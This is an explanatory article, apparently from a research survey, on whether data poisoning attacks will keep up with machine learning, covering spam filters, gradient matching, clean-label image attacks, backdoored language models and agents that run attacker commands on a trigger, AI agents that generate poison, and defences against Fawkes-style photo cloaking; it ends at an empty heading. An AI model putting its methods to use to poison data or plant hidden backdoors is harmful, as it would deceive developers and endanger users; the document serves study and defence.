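# Will data poisoning attacks keep pace with advances in machine learning?

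## What data poisoning is and what keeping pace would mean

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker only has to put altered text, images or labels where the developer will collect them, without breaking into the developer's computers or touching the finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and large language models. Learning algorithms have changed a great deal since then and are still changing, and it is an open question whether the attacks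 will keep working against new ones.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker runs the training and hands over a corrupted model. The review calls that "model poisoning" and keeps "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the data. The difference matters for any forecast because someone who controls the training procedure can refit the attack to each new algorithm, while someone who only posts web pages has to hope that the pages still work.

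### How a few examples change a model

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the answer in the data, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this with the next example. The algorithm doesn't check who wrote an example or why.

A spam filter that counts words gives a simple example of poisoning. Suppose it learns from 1,000 emails, half labelled spam and half legitimate. For each word, the filter divides the word's frequency in legitimate mail by its frequency in spam, after adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The result is the factor by which that word raises the odds that a new message is legitimate. An attacker then adds five messages labelled legitimate, all containing an obscure botanical term that appears nowhere else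 in the data. The adjusted counts for the term are six in legitimate mail and one in spam, so it multiplies the odds by about six. With twenty such messages the factor is about twenty, enough to get a good deal of spam that contains the term past the filter. Ordinary mail never contains the term, so the filter still sorts ordinary mail as well as before.

Changing the meaning of a common word takes far more work. Say "meeting" appears in 100 of the legitimate messages and 10 of the spam messages. To make the word neutral, the attacker must add about 113 messages that contain it and are labeled "spam". If the filter learns from a hundred times as much mail in the same proportions, the attacker needs more than 11,000, but still only five for the botanical term. This is because the extra mail adds evidence about "meeting" but none about a term that doesn't appear in it. Neural networks do not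 count words in this way, so experiments are needed to find out whether they share the weakness.

### What the attacker can aim for

Some attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability attacks, lower a model's overall quality. In one of their examples, a real counterpart of the toy filter began to reject genuine messages after researchers planted spam filled with words from legitimate email. Routine accuracy tests usually reveal such damage, so the developer has a chance to catch it before release.

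A targeted attack changes a model's answers to one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. For example, the attacker might want a malware detector to pass one particular file. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) points out that the attacker doesn't need to alter the chosen input when the model is used, because the poisoned model already gets it wrong.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the first backdoor attack of this kind on image classifiers, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor therefore works on any number of inputs, but the attacker has to plant the trigger in each one, according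 to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field.

Attackers no longer always have to plant a trigger after training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to operate a computer through typed commands, and poisoned them to run a command of the attacker's choice when they encountered a trigger. One trigger was a kind of file path that can occur naturally on the victim's machine. Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning either. On a set of general benchmarks, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

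Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears. Studies differ in what they count as an appearance, so their percentages are rarely comparable. Hu and colleagues mostly let the model attempt each prompt 32 times and count a success if the behaviour appears at least once, reasoning that a deployed system will meet the trigger often. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They call this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor because the gibberish appears only with the trigger. For that experiment they reported no success rate. They measured the rise in perplexity (roughly, how improbable the output is as text) and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

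### Where the data enters, and who can reach it

A modern language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous body of mostly public text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Preference training uses comparisons between responses, often made by people, to make the model produce more of the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a reward strengthens its better attempts. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences or, as in the pipeline of Hu and colleagues, from an automatic check on whether the task was done.

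Almost anyone can try to get text into pretraining data. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the gibberish experiments with two British institutes, notes that personal websites and blog posts can end up there. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites work on image models in which poisoning through edits to public web content cost about 60 dollars. But a developer may not train on a page that an attacker publishes, and Anthropic judges that this uncertainty has held attackers back more than the number of examples they can write.

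The literature disagrees about how exposed post-training data is to poisoning. Hu and colleagues treat it as privately curated and usually safe. Anwar and colleagues count fine-tuning and preference data among the partly untrusted sources, since much of it comes from crowdworkers, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds open community contributions that are hard to vet. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate outside contractors, but concede that there is little research on how practical this would be. Each view is probably right about some developers. A small firm that downloads a community dataset gives attackers a route that a laboratory avoids by writing its own fine-tuning examples. In reinforcement learning with automatic checking, the model generates most of the text itself, so an outsider would have to tamper with the tasks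 or the checker.

Poisoning is therefore slow for an attacker who can act only through the web, because a page posted today has to work on a model that someone designs next year. In the scenario of Hu and colleagues, the attacker does not know the model's architecture, the rest of its training data or its eventual chat format, and the effect has to last through every later stage of training. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker commits to the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

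### Poison rate, poison count and the size of models

The amount of poison in an attack can be stated as a poison rate, the fraction of all training data that is poisoned, or as a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples. For years researchers mostly reported the rate, which rises and falls with the count when the dataset's size is fixed. But larger models are trained on larger datasets, where the same poison count is a lower poison rate.

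The standard account of why comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more data, and fitted the results to a formula for the model's prediction error, or loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. The computation needed is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must train a larger model on fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the exponents α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. A developer who doubles the model should therefore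 double the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same computation on far less text. "Compute-optimal" or "Chinchilla-optimal" training has since meant about 20 tokens per parameter.

Suppose an attacker gets 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each into the data of three models trained at this ratio. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

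| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison count | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 100 documents | 0.0005% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 documents | 0.00005% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 100 documents | 0.000005% |

The attacker has done the same work in every row, and the rate has fallen a hundredfold.

In practice it can fall further, because many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the low cost of running a small model trained on more data than the rule recommends. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of data on models that anyone can download, put recent ones at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, after growth of 3.1 times a year since 2022. The ratio varies widely between models. Epoch AI lists about 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1-405B, the largest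 model in Meta's Llama 3.1 series, and about 248 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Whether growth protects models depends on which of the two measures governs an attack's success. If an attacker needs 0.1% of the data, a common assumption in earlier pretraining studies, then growth does protect them. Poisoning a model like Chinchilla would take 1.4 billion tokens, or more than 800,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. If a fixed count suffices, as Souly and colleagues found with 250 documents on models of up to 13 billion parameters, growth offers no such protection, and training on more web text gives the attacker more places to put the documents. More clean data may dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to have better sample efficiency, meaning that they need fewer examples to learn a pattern, including a planted one.

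Counting documents is also ambiguous, because documents differ in length. Anthropic remarks that an attacker sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer. Converting to tokens makes the amounts easier to compare. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, and the lowest poison rate at which Hu and colleagues report any success, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, comes to 500,000. These amounts are close, though they were used to teach very different behaviours.

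### Sophistication and effectiveness

People who ask whether poisoning will keep pace often mean both its sophistication and its effectiveness. Sophistication is how much design goes into the poisoned examples, and effectiveness is how much effect the attacker gets from a given amount of poison. Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning have been growing steadily in both sophistication and impact. That fairly describes the research record, but it leaves open whether the growing impact depends on the growing sophistication.

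A poisoning attack can become more effective as models grow, even if nobody improves the attack. Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, with the same style of poisoned document at the same 0.1% rate. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate after all post-training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts showed the behaviour. These models are small by current standards, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

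The same experiments also show that the design of the poison matters. An older style of poison imitates conversations in which the assistant misbehaves. Hu and colleagues introduced documents that state the rule linking trigger and behaviour in plain prose, and these were more effective in most configurations at the same poison rate. So attacks can become more effective because attackers design better poison or because models learn more readily from it, and we can't tell which from the number of papers presenting ingenious new attacks.

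A fair test of "keeping pace" would be to run an old attack, with the same number of poisoned examples, against each new generation of models. If the attack still works, attackers can keep up without further effort. If it fails, they keep pace only if a new design restores the effect with resources they have.

Forecasters take three positions on whether attacks will keep pace. Some expect them to, because attackers will redesign their poison as learning algorithms change. Others expect attacks to fall behind, because data filtering, longer post-training and new training methods will weaken poison faster than attackers can adapt it. A third group thinks attacks won't need to become sophisticated, because models that learn more from fewer examples will also learn more from crude poison.

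## The case that poisoning attacks will keep pace

People who expect poisoning to keep pace believe that the improvements that make a learning algorithm useful also help attackers. A model that can learn a rare pattern from fewer examples can also learn a planted one from fewer. Every new training stage takes in data that someone may be able to tamper with. Researchers have so far found attacks on each major kind of learner, and AI systems can now help them design more. The claim about past attacks has the most evidence, though that evidence is weaker than a list of papers reporting successful attacks would suggest.

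### Learning from rare examples

Many facts appear on only a few web pages, and developers want their models to learn them. The training algorithm learns facts that an attacker made up in the same way. In *BadNets*, an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) compared backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make an ordinary model go wrong. They saw adversarial examples as bugs that researchers might one day fix, but expected backdoors to remain a threat even then, because recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is a normal use of a neural network.

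*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) adds that poisoning could become easier as models and datasets grow, if a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough.

Better learning helps an attacker most when the trigger, like the botanical term in the spam example, never occurs in clean data. When the attacker wants to plant a falsehood about a well-known subject, a better learner also learns more from the many true documents about that subject.

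### More stages and more sources of data

New ways of building models have repeatedly given attackers new opportunities. By 2017 many developers built image classifiers by downloading a network that someone else had trained and adapting it to their own task, a practice known as transfer learning. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a classifier of American traffic signs and then retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived, and accuracy on images with the trigger fell by 25% on average. The attacker ran the original training, so Fendley and colleagues would call this model poisoning, but attackers couldn't use the route when everyone trained their own networks.

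Some systems also learn from their users. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or correct its verdicts. A malicious user could gradually poison it by submitting wrong corrections.

Agents bring further sources of data that attackers can tamper with. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called AgentPoison that tampers with an agent's long-term memory or with the knowledge base it consults. Another attack in the survey changes an agent's intermediate steps, for instance by making it use an unsafe tool, but leaves the final answer correct. Tampering with a memory doesn't change the model's parameters, so it would be data poisoning in the strict sense only if the developer later trained a model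 on records of what the agent did.

But a new training stage can also hinder an attacker. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) expects future attackers to target continually updated models by feeding in poison over many rounds, but it also says that these models resist traditional poisoning better than models trained once on a fixed dataset. Post-training likewise gives an attacker more data to tamper with, but it also puts more clean training between a poisoned web page and the finished model. Attackers therefore have a growing number of routes to try, but any one attempt may be less likely to work than before.

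### From spam filters to support vector machines

According to 150sec, a news site, Paul Graham's essay "A Plan for Spam" recast spam filtering as a statistical learning problem in August 2002. Attacks followed quickly. In 2004, three researchers at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that the filter's precision, the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

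In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues formalized this trick by asking which email, once the filter had learned it as spam, would most raise the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. In SpamBayes, the filter they attacked, each word has its own score, and adding one word doesn't affect the score of another. The best attack email therefore contains every word that the victim's mail might contain, which a dictionary nearly does. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless to most people. But the emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. A more selective version, meant to block one particular message such as a competitor's bid, succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker knew enough about the wording.

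Poisoning support vector machines, which date from the early 1990s, needed a different approach. These models separate two classes with a boundary whose position depends on the training examples nearest to it. Adding one example can shift the boundary in ways that are hard to guess. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) worked out how the boundary moves when the planted example changes slightly. They then adjusted the example step by step in whichever direction raised the error most. They trained the classifier on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell apart pairs such as 7 and 1. In their example runs, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, which the researchers admit is generally unrealistic, though an attacker could use a similar sample of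 data instead.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Both attacks solve the same mathematical problem. Let D be the clean data, P the poisoned examples, θ the model's parameters and L the loss that training reduces. A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. The attacker's problem is then:

choose P to maximise A(θ\*(P)), where θ\*(P) is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P; θ)

Researchers call this a bilevel optimisation. The attacker chooses the poison at the outer level, and the developer trains a model on the resulting data at the inner level. To improve the poison, the attacker has to know how a small change in P would alter the trained parameters.

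For a word-counting filter, the inner level is a simple formula. For a support vector machine, training has a single best solution, where no direction lowers the loss any further. That condition gives a set of equations that the attacker can use to calculate how the solution shifts when the poison changes.

Neither shortcut works for deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers. Developers usually stop training them before they reach an exact minimum, so the equations hold only roughly. Solving the equations also takes too much memory and time. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that the standard method needs memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters and time proportional to the cube. Even their small network for recognising digits had more than 450,000 parameters, so the method would need to store a table of about 200 billion numbers.

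An attacker could instead trace the effect of the poison back through every step of training. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of steps at about 100,000 in its small-scale setting, and numerical errors build up along the way. The attacker would have to repeat the whole calculation each time the poison changed. Even then, the result would fit only one training run, and the developer's run would differ because it starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order.

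Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to reduce the computation this required by retracing a shortened training run backwards. On a spam dataset, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error of two simple linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. But adding 10 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones barely changed the error of the deeper digit-recognition network, while the same amount of poison raised a simpler classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, at least to small amounts of poison. Deep networks had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, but in 2017 the most carefully designed attack of the time still had little effect on the one it was tested on.

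### Deep networks and clean labels

In *BadNets*, published the same month, Gu and colleagues avoided the two-level problem by planting a backdoor with marked and mislabelled training images. Their street-sign classifier classified stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percent.

False labels have an obvious weakness, because a person who checks the data can notice a stop sign labelled as something else. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, removed it with images that look normal and carry the right label. They used the fact that a network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, before the last layer decides on a class. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to call one particular photo of a fish, t, a dog. The attacker starts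 with an ordinary photo of a dog, b, and looks for a new image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f gives an image's features. The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the dog. The number β sets the balance between them.

In transfer learning, where only the last layer changes, this attack worked with one altered image. The last layer learns to put the altered dog image on the "dog" side of its boundary, and the fish image, which has almost the same features, ends up on that side too. Shafahi and colleagues ran the experiment 1,099 times with different targets and succeeded every time. They point out that the task was unusually easy to poison, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly.

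When training changed all the layers, the single poisoned image failed. The network adjusted its early layers until the image had ordinary features for its class again, while the target's features stayed where they were. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to reach success rates of up to 60%. Here the more flexible learner was harder to poison, which goes against the idea that better learning always helps the attacker.

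These attackers also had to know the network they were attacking. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, designed poison to work on networks the attacker has never seen. In April 2020 Huang and colleagues returned to the two-level problem with an approximation that needs less computation. Their method simulates only the next two steps of training, rather than all of it. It averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the poison doesn't depend on one network's parameters. This was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. Making 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, took about six hours on one graphics processor.

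### How gradient matching works

The method was still too slow for large datasets. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., September 2020) replaced it with gradient matching, which doesn't look ahead.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Training repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target image with the false label that the attacker wants, and let g_p be the gradient on the poisoned images with their correct labels. Gradient matching adjusts the poisoned images to make these two gradients point the same way, which means making their cosine similarity as large as possible:

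cos(g_t, g_p) = (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

If training takes a step of size η against g_p, the attacker's loss changes by about −η(g_t · g_p). In a two-parameter model with g_t = (3, 4) and g_p = (4, 3), the product g_t · g_p is 24 and the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A step of size 0.01 lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.24, even though the target image isn't in the training data. If g_p were (−4, 3), the product would be zero and the step would leave the attacker's loss almost unchanged.

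This is an approximation because the gradients change as the parameters change. The attacker matches the gradients for one already-trained network and hopes they stay roughly matched throughout someone else's training run. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay matched and the steps are small enough, ordinary training brings the attacker's loss to a point where it stops changing. They also found that, during training, the similarity between the gradients stayed positive on average with poison in the data and was negative without it.

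Geiping and colleagues estimated that the method of Huang and colleagues would need more than 500 days on a graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. Gradient matching needed less than four hours. The attacker changed 0.05% of the images, altering each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, and the model gave the chosen photograph the attacker's label in 80% of trials. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a common type of network, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for Huang and colleagues' method and 1.25% for the feature-based attack of Shafahi and colleagues.

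Two of their experiments support the idea that attackers can adapt. Developers often crop, shift and flip training images at random, which is known as data augmentation. When the attacker ignored this, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker included the same random changes in the design of the poison, the rate rose to 91.25%. In the other experiment, poison designed on one type of network worked only 8% of the time on a quite different type, and designing it on three types together raised that to 35%. In both cases a moderate redesign recovered much of the loss, although the attackers knew which change to prepare for.

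Attacks can become simpler as they improve. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tried to ruin a classifier's overall accuracy without solving the two-level optimization problem. They altered each training image until a fixed, already trained network misclassified it, then released the images with their original labels. A new classifier trained on those images got 6.25% of ordinary test images right, compared with 94.56% for one trained on clean data and 19.85% under the best earlier attack. However, they altered the whole training set, which suits a company that wants to make its own data useless to others. When they mixed in clean images, the model did about as well as one trained on the clean images alone.

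### Language models

The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, dates from 2017. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists the main poisoning attacks since then. In 2021 researchers hid the link between trigger and behaviour, making the poisoned examples hard to spot. By 2024 others had shown that backdoors could survive safety training and that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. Studies of poisoning during pretraining followed in 2025.

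Some of this work continues the mathematical tradition. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* says that attacks are becoming more sophisticated, and cites methods that use gradients to find triggers that defences are likely to miss. But Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did not solve the two-level problem for their pretraining attacks. Souly and colleagues put gibberish after a trigger, and Hu and colleagues wrote imitation conversations and plain statements of the rule. A likely reason is that even a short look ahead takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. The new ideas concern what the poisoned text should say and how to get it into the data.

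### How far the record can be trusted

The attacks on image classifiers look much less dependable in independent tests. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) repeated four published attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. Data augmentation reduced the success rate of feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues) from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target photograph left to right reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, so the attack would hardly work on a real object photographed from changing angles. Some of the original papers had also used only 30 or 50 trials, or always the same pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes.

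They then tested every attack under the same conditions. The developer trained a network from scratch with ordinary methods, and the attacker could alter 500 images in CIFAR-10 or 250 in TinyImageNet, a larger and harder set. No pixel could change by more than 8 levels out of 255. They also tested two newer attacks, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which is related to convex polytope.

| Attack | Near-original conditions | Common test, CIFAR-10 | Common test, TinyImageNet |
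|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (2018) | 92% | 1.33% | 4% |
| Clean-label backdoor (2018) | 86% | 1% | 0% |
| Convex polytope (2019) | 88% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (2019) | 69% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope (2020) | not measured | 2.33% | 44% |
| Gradient matching (2020) | not measured | 26% | 32% |

Some of these failures are unsurprising. Feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor were meant for transfer learning, so training from scratch removes the conditions they rely on. The clean-label backdoor's failure is more informative because that attack had already been tested on networks trained from scratch. Its success rate still fell from 86% to 1% when the networks were more typical and the limit on visible changes was stricter.

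The table gives mixed support to the view that attacks will keep pace. All four older attacks failed almost completely without a redesign. The two attacks from 2020 did much better on at least one of the datasets, so redesign helped, but both succeeded less than half the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the methods posed no practical threat and that some recent ones were a cause for concern. They also called the future advancement of attacks "inevitable", a forecast that their tests could not confirm.

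The published record is also selective. Researchers choose which learners to attack, and they seldom publish failed attacks. The result of Muñoz-González and colleagues on deep networks is a rare exception, and it appeared in a paper that also reported successful attacks. If some training methods had defeated every attempt to poison them, there would be little published evidence of it.

The delays between new learning methods and attacks on them are also hard to interpret, because we can't tell how much of each delay was due to difficulty and how much to lack of interest. The first attacks on learning spam filters came about two years after Graham's essay, but support vector machines were around for some twenty years before Biggio and colleagues attacked them. Deep networks had been successful for five years when *BadNets* appeared, and for eight when gradient matching did. The record does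 support the modest claim that researchers who kept trying eventually found some attack on each major kind of learner. Attackers who work through the web need more than that, because their poison has to work on future models.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, reports that attacks have become more sophisticated as attackers have gained better hardware. It predicts, however, that poisoning will become more expensive because developers will train models with built-in detection, and that the expense could deter some attackers. But gradient matching cut the cost of an attack about three-thousandfold within months, although this was against developers who used no special defences.

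### Using AI to design poison

Human specialists designed all the attacks described so far, and there are few of them. AI systems could remove that limit. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) presents a system in which language-model agents produce backdoor data with no human involvement, from choosing a trigger that fits the context to revising the results. The system is intended for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The poisoned data was highly effective across a range of tasks and models, and existing defences had trouble detecting it or undoing its effects. More capable models might learn to write training data that passes a developer's safety screen but still makes another model misbehave.

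The best evidence of what automated research can do comes from defensive work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. Four agents surveyed existing research, then five others, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, trained a model with it, received a score from a separate evaluator and shared the result with the others. Anthropic reports that the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger.

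The agents had a clear numerical goal and could make many cheap attempts. Someone designing poison has the same advantages, since the attack success rate is a number and small open models cost little to train. An automated attacker could try one kind of poison after another, train a small model on each and keep whatever worked, without having to solve the two-level problem mathematically. This implies that attack design will speed up as models improve and will no longer depend on how many specialists take an interest.

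But the attacker can only practise on a substitute, because the developer's data filters, training recipe and finished model are usually secret. Poison that works on a small open model may fail on a larger one that goes through months of further training. The developer can run the same kind of automated search on the real system, often with a stronger model than the public can use. Automation therefore gives attackers more expertise but not better access, and access may be harder to get than expertise when poisoning through the web.

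## The case that poisoning attacks will fall behind

An attacker who works through the web has to publish the poison before the developer decides how to train the model. The developer can keep the data for years and train on it again whenever a better method appears. People who expect poisoning to fall behind think this order favours the developer even without data filtering, which removes some of the poison. They can also point to mathematical work on training methods that limit how much each poisoned example can affect the model.

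### Poisoned photos against facial recognition

Some companies collect photos from social media and build search engines that can identify a stranger from a new picture of their face. In July 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program that makes hard-to-see changes to people's photos before they post them. A search engine that has collected the altered photos should then fail to recognise the same person in an ordinary picture. LowKey, which another group released in January 2021, works on the same principle. Here the person protecting their privacy is the attacker, and the company is the defender.

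In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue that such programs cannot protect anyone for long. They start from the standard test of this kind of poison, a one-round game. The attacker alters a set of photos but leaves the names on them correct. The defender trains a model on these photos and then gives it a new, unaltered photo of the attacker. The attacker wins if the model gets the name wrong and the alterations were too small for people to notice.

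Real companies keep collecting photos, so the researchers propose a game with many rounds. In each round the attacker publishes more photos and the defender adds them to the earlier ones. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the attacker can't change photos that the defender already has. If in round 10 the defender finds a training method that resists all the poison published up to round 6, it can train on the photos from the first six rounds and ignore everything newer, however much the poison has improved since. The researchers call this a retroactive defence. It works because faces change slowly, so a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30.

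The defender can get such a method in two ways. An "oblivious" trainer knows nothing about the attack and waits for others to develop better recognition models. An "adaptive" trainer obtains the attacker's program, which is easy if the program is public, alters many photos with it and trains a model on them that works despite the alterations. The attacker can't adapt like this, because the company keeps its model private and users never find out whether their altered photos worked. A program that altered each user's photos in a secret, random way might stop an adaptive trainer, but not an oblivious one, and designing such a program was an unsolved problem.

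### What happened to Fawkes and LowKey

The researchers tested this on FaceScrub, a set of more than 50,000 images of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the attacker and altered all of their training photos, which made up 70% of their pictures. A feature extractor, a network already trained on other faces, computed the features of every photo. The system then labeled each test photo with the name from the most similar training photo. The researchers repeated this with 20 different celebrities as the attacker and averaged the error rate on the attackers' unaltered photos.

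The programs worked well against WebFace, an older feature extractor. The error rate was 55% to 77%, depending on the program, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing. Results on the other extractors varied much more.

| Program | Older extractors | MagFace (March 2021) | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Works only on WebFace, which it was designed to fool | Fails | Fails |
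| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | 100% error on Celeb1M, its new target; also works on FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace | Fails | Fails |
| LowKey (January 2021) | Works on all of them | Works | 16% error |

The researchers adapted CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021, to faces. The adapted model got about 8% of ordinary photos wrong. LowKey still doubled that error rate, but most of its protection was gone.

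Updating Fawkes to version 1.0 didn't protect people who had already used the earlier version. Version 1.0 alone raised the error rate on Celeb1M to 100%, but the rate was 6% when half of a person's photos carried the old alterations and half the new ones. Even one unaltered photo online could greatly reduce a person's protection.

The release dates weaken these results as evidence that waiting for newer models defeats poisoning. Fawkes 1.0 came out after MagFace and CLIP, so it failed against models that already existed. The original Fawkes failed against most of the models that predated it. LowKey worked against MagFace, which was newer. LowKey's failure against the adapted CLIP fits the argument best, because the adaptation used a newer technique, although CLIP itself appeared in the same month as LowKey.

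That adaptation also shows that a more accurate model isn't always more resistant to poison. Ordinary fine-tuning on faces raised CLIP's accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. The researchers recovered the resistance by mixing the fine-tuned model's parameters with the original's, which lowered the accuracy to 92%. An oblivious trainer who picked the most accurate version would have ended up with a vulnerable one. A company could avoid choosing between accuracy and resistance by running an accurate model first and using a resistant one when the first finds no close match. In the researchers' tests, this combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and still resisted the poison.

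In a separate experiment covering a longer period, researchers altered ImageNet photographs to fool four leading image classifiers of 2015, then showed them to newer ones. A network from December 2015 labelled 8% of them correctly, one from July 2017 labelled 25%, and one from October 2020 labelled 57%, against 83% on unaltered photographs. Progress was uneven, since a network from May 2019 scored 26% when one from a year earlier had scored 49%. The researchers altered test photographs, not training data, so this is only indirect evidence about poisoning. But Fawkes and LowKey rely on the same kind of alteration, and it lost much of its effect within five years.

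The adaptive trainer had more consistent success. The researchers ran the programs on photos of 265 of the celebrities and fine-tuned WebFace to give altered and unaltered photos of a person the same name. When other celebrities then played the attacker, the error rate was no higher for them than for the average person. The researchers also trained a detector on photos of 25 people. When tested on photos of 20 others, it flagged 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. Detection depends on which program the detector learns from. A detector trained only on LowKey found 43.9% of the photos altered by Fawkes, although one trained on Fawkes found nearly all of those altered by LowKey.

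The tests used tidy datasets with one attacker at a time, which may have made the trainer's task easier. They also favoured the attacker in some respects. For example, the system had to name the person correctly on the first attempt, while a police officer might accept a list of 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race over such photos and that people who want protection need legislation.

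### Glaze and Nightshade

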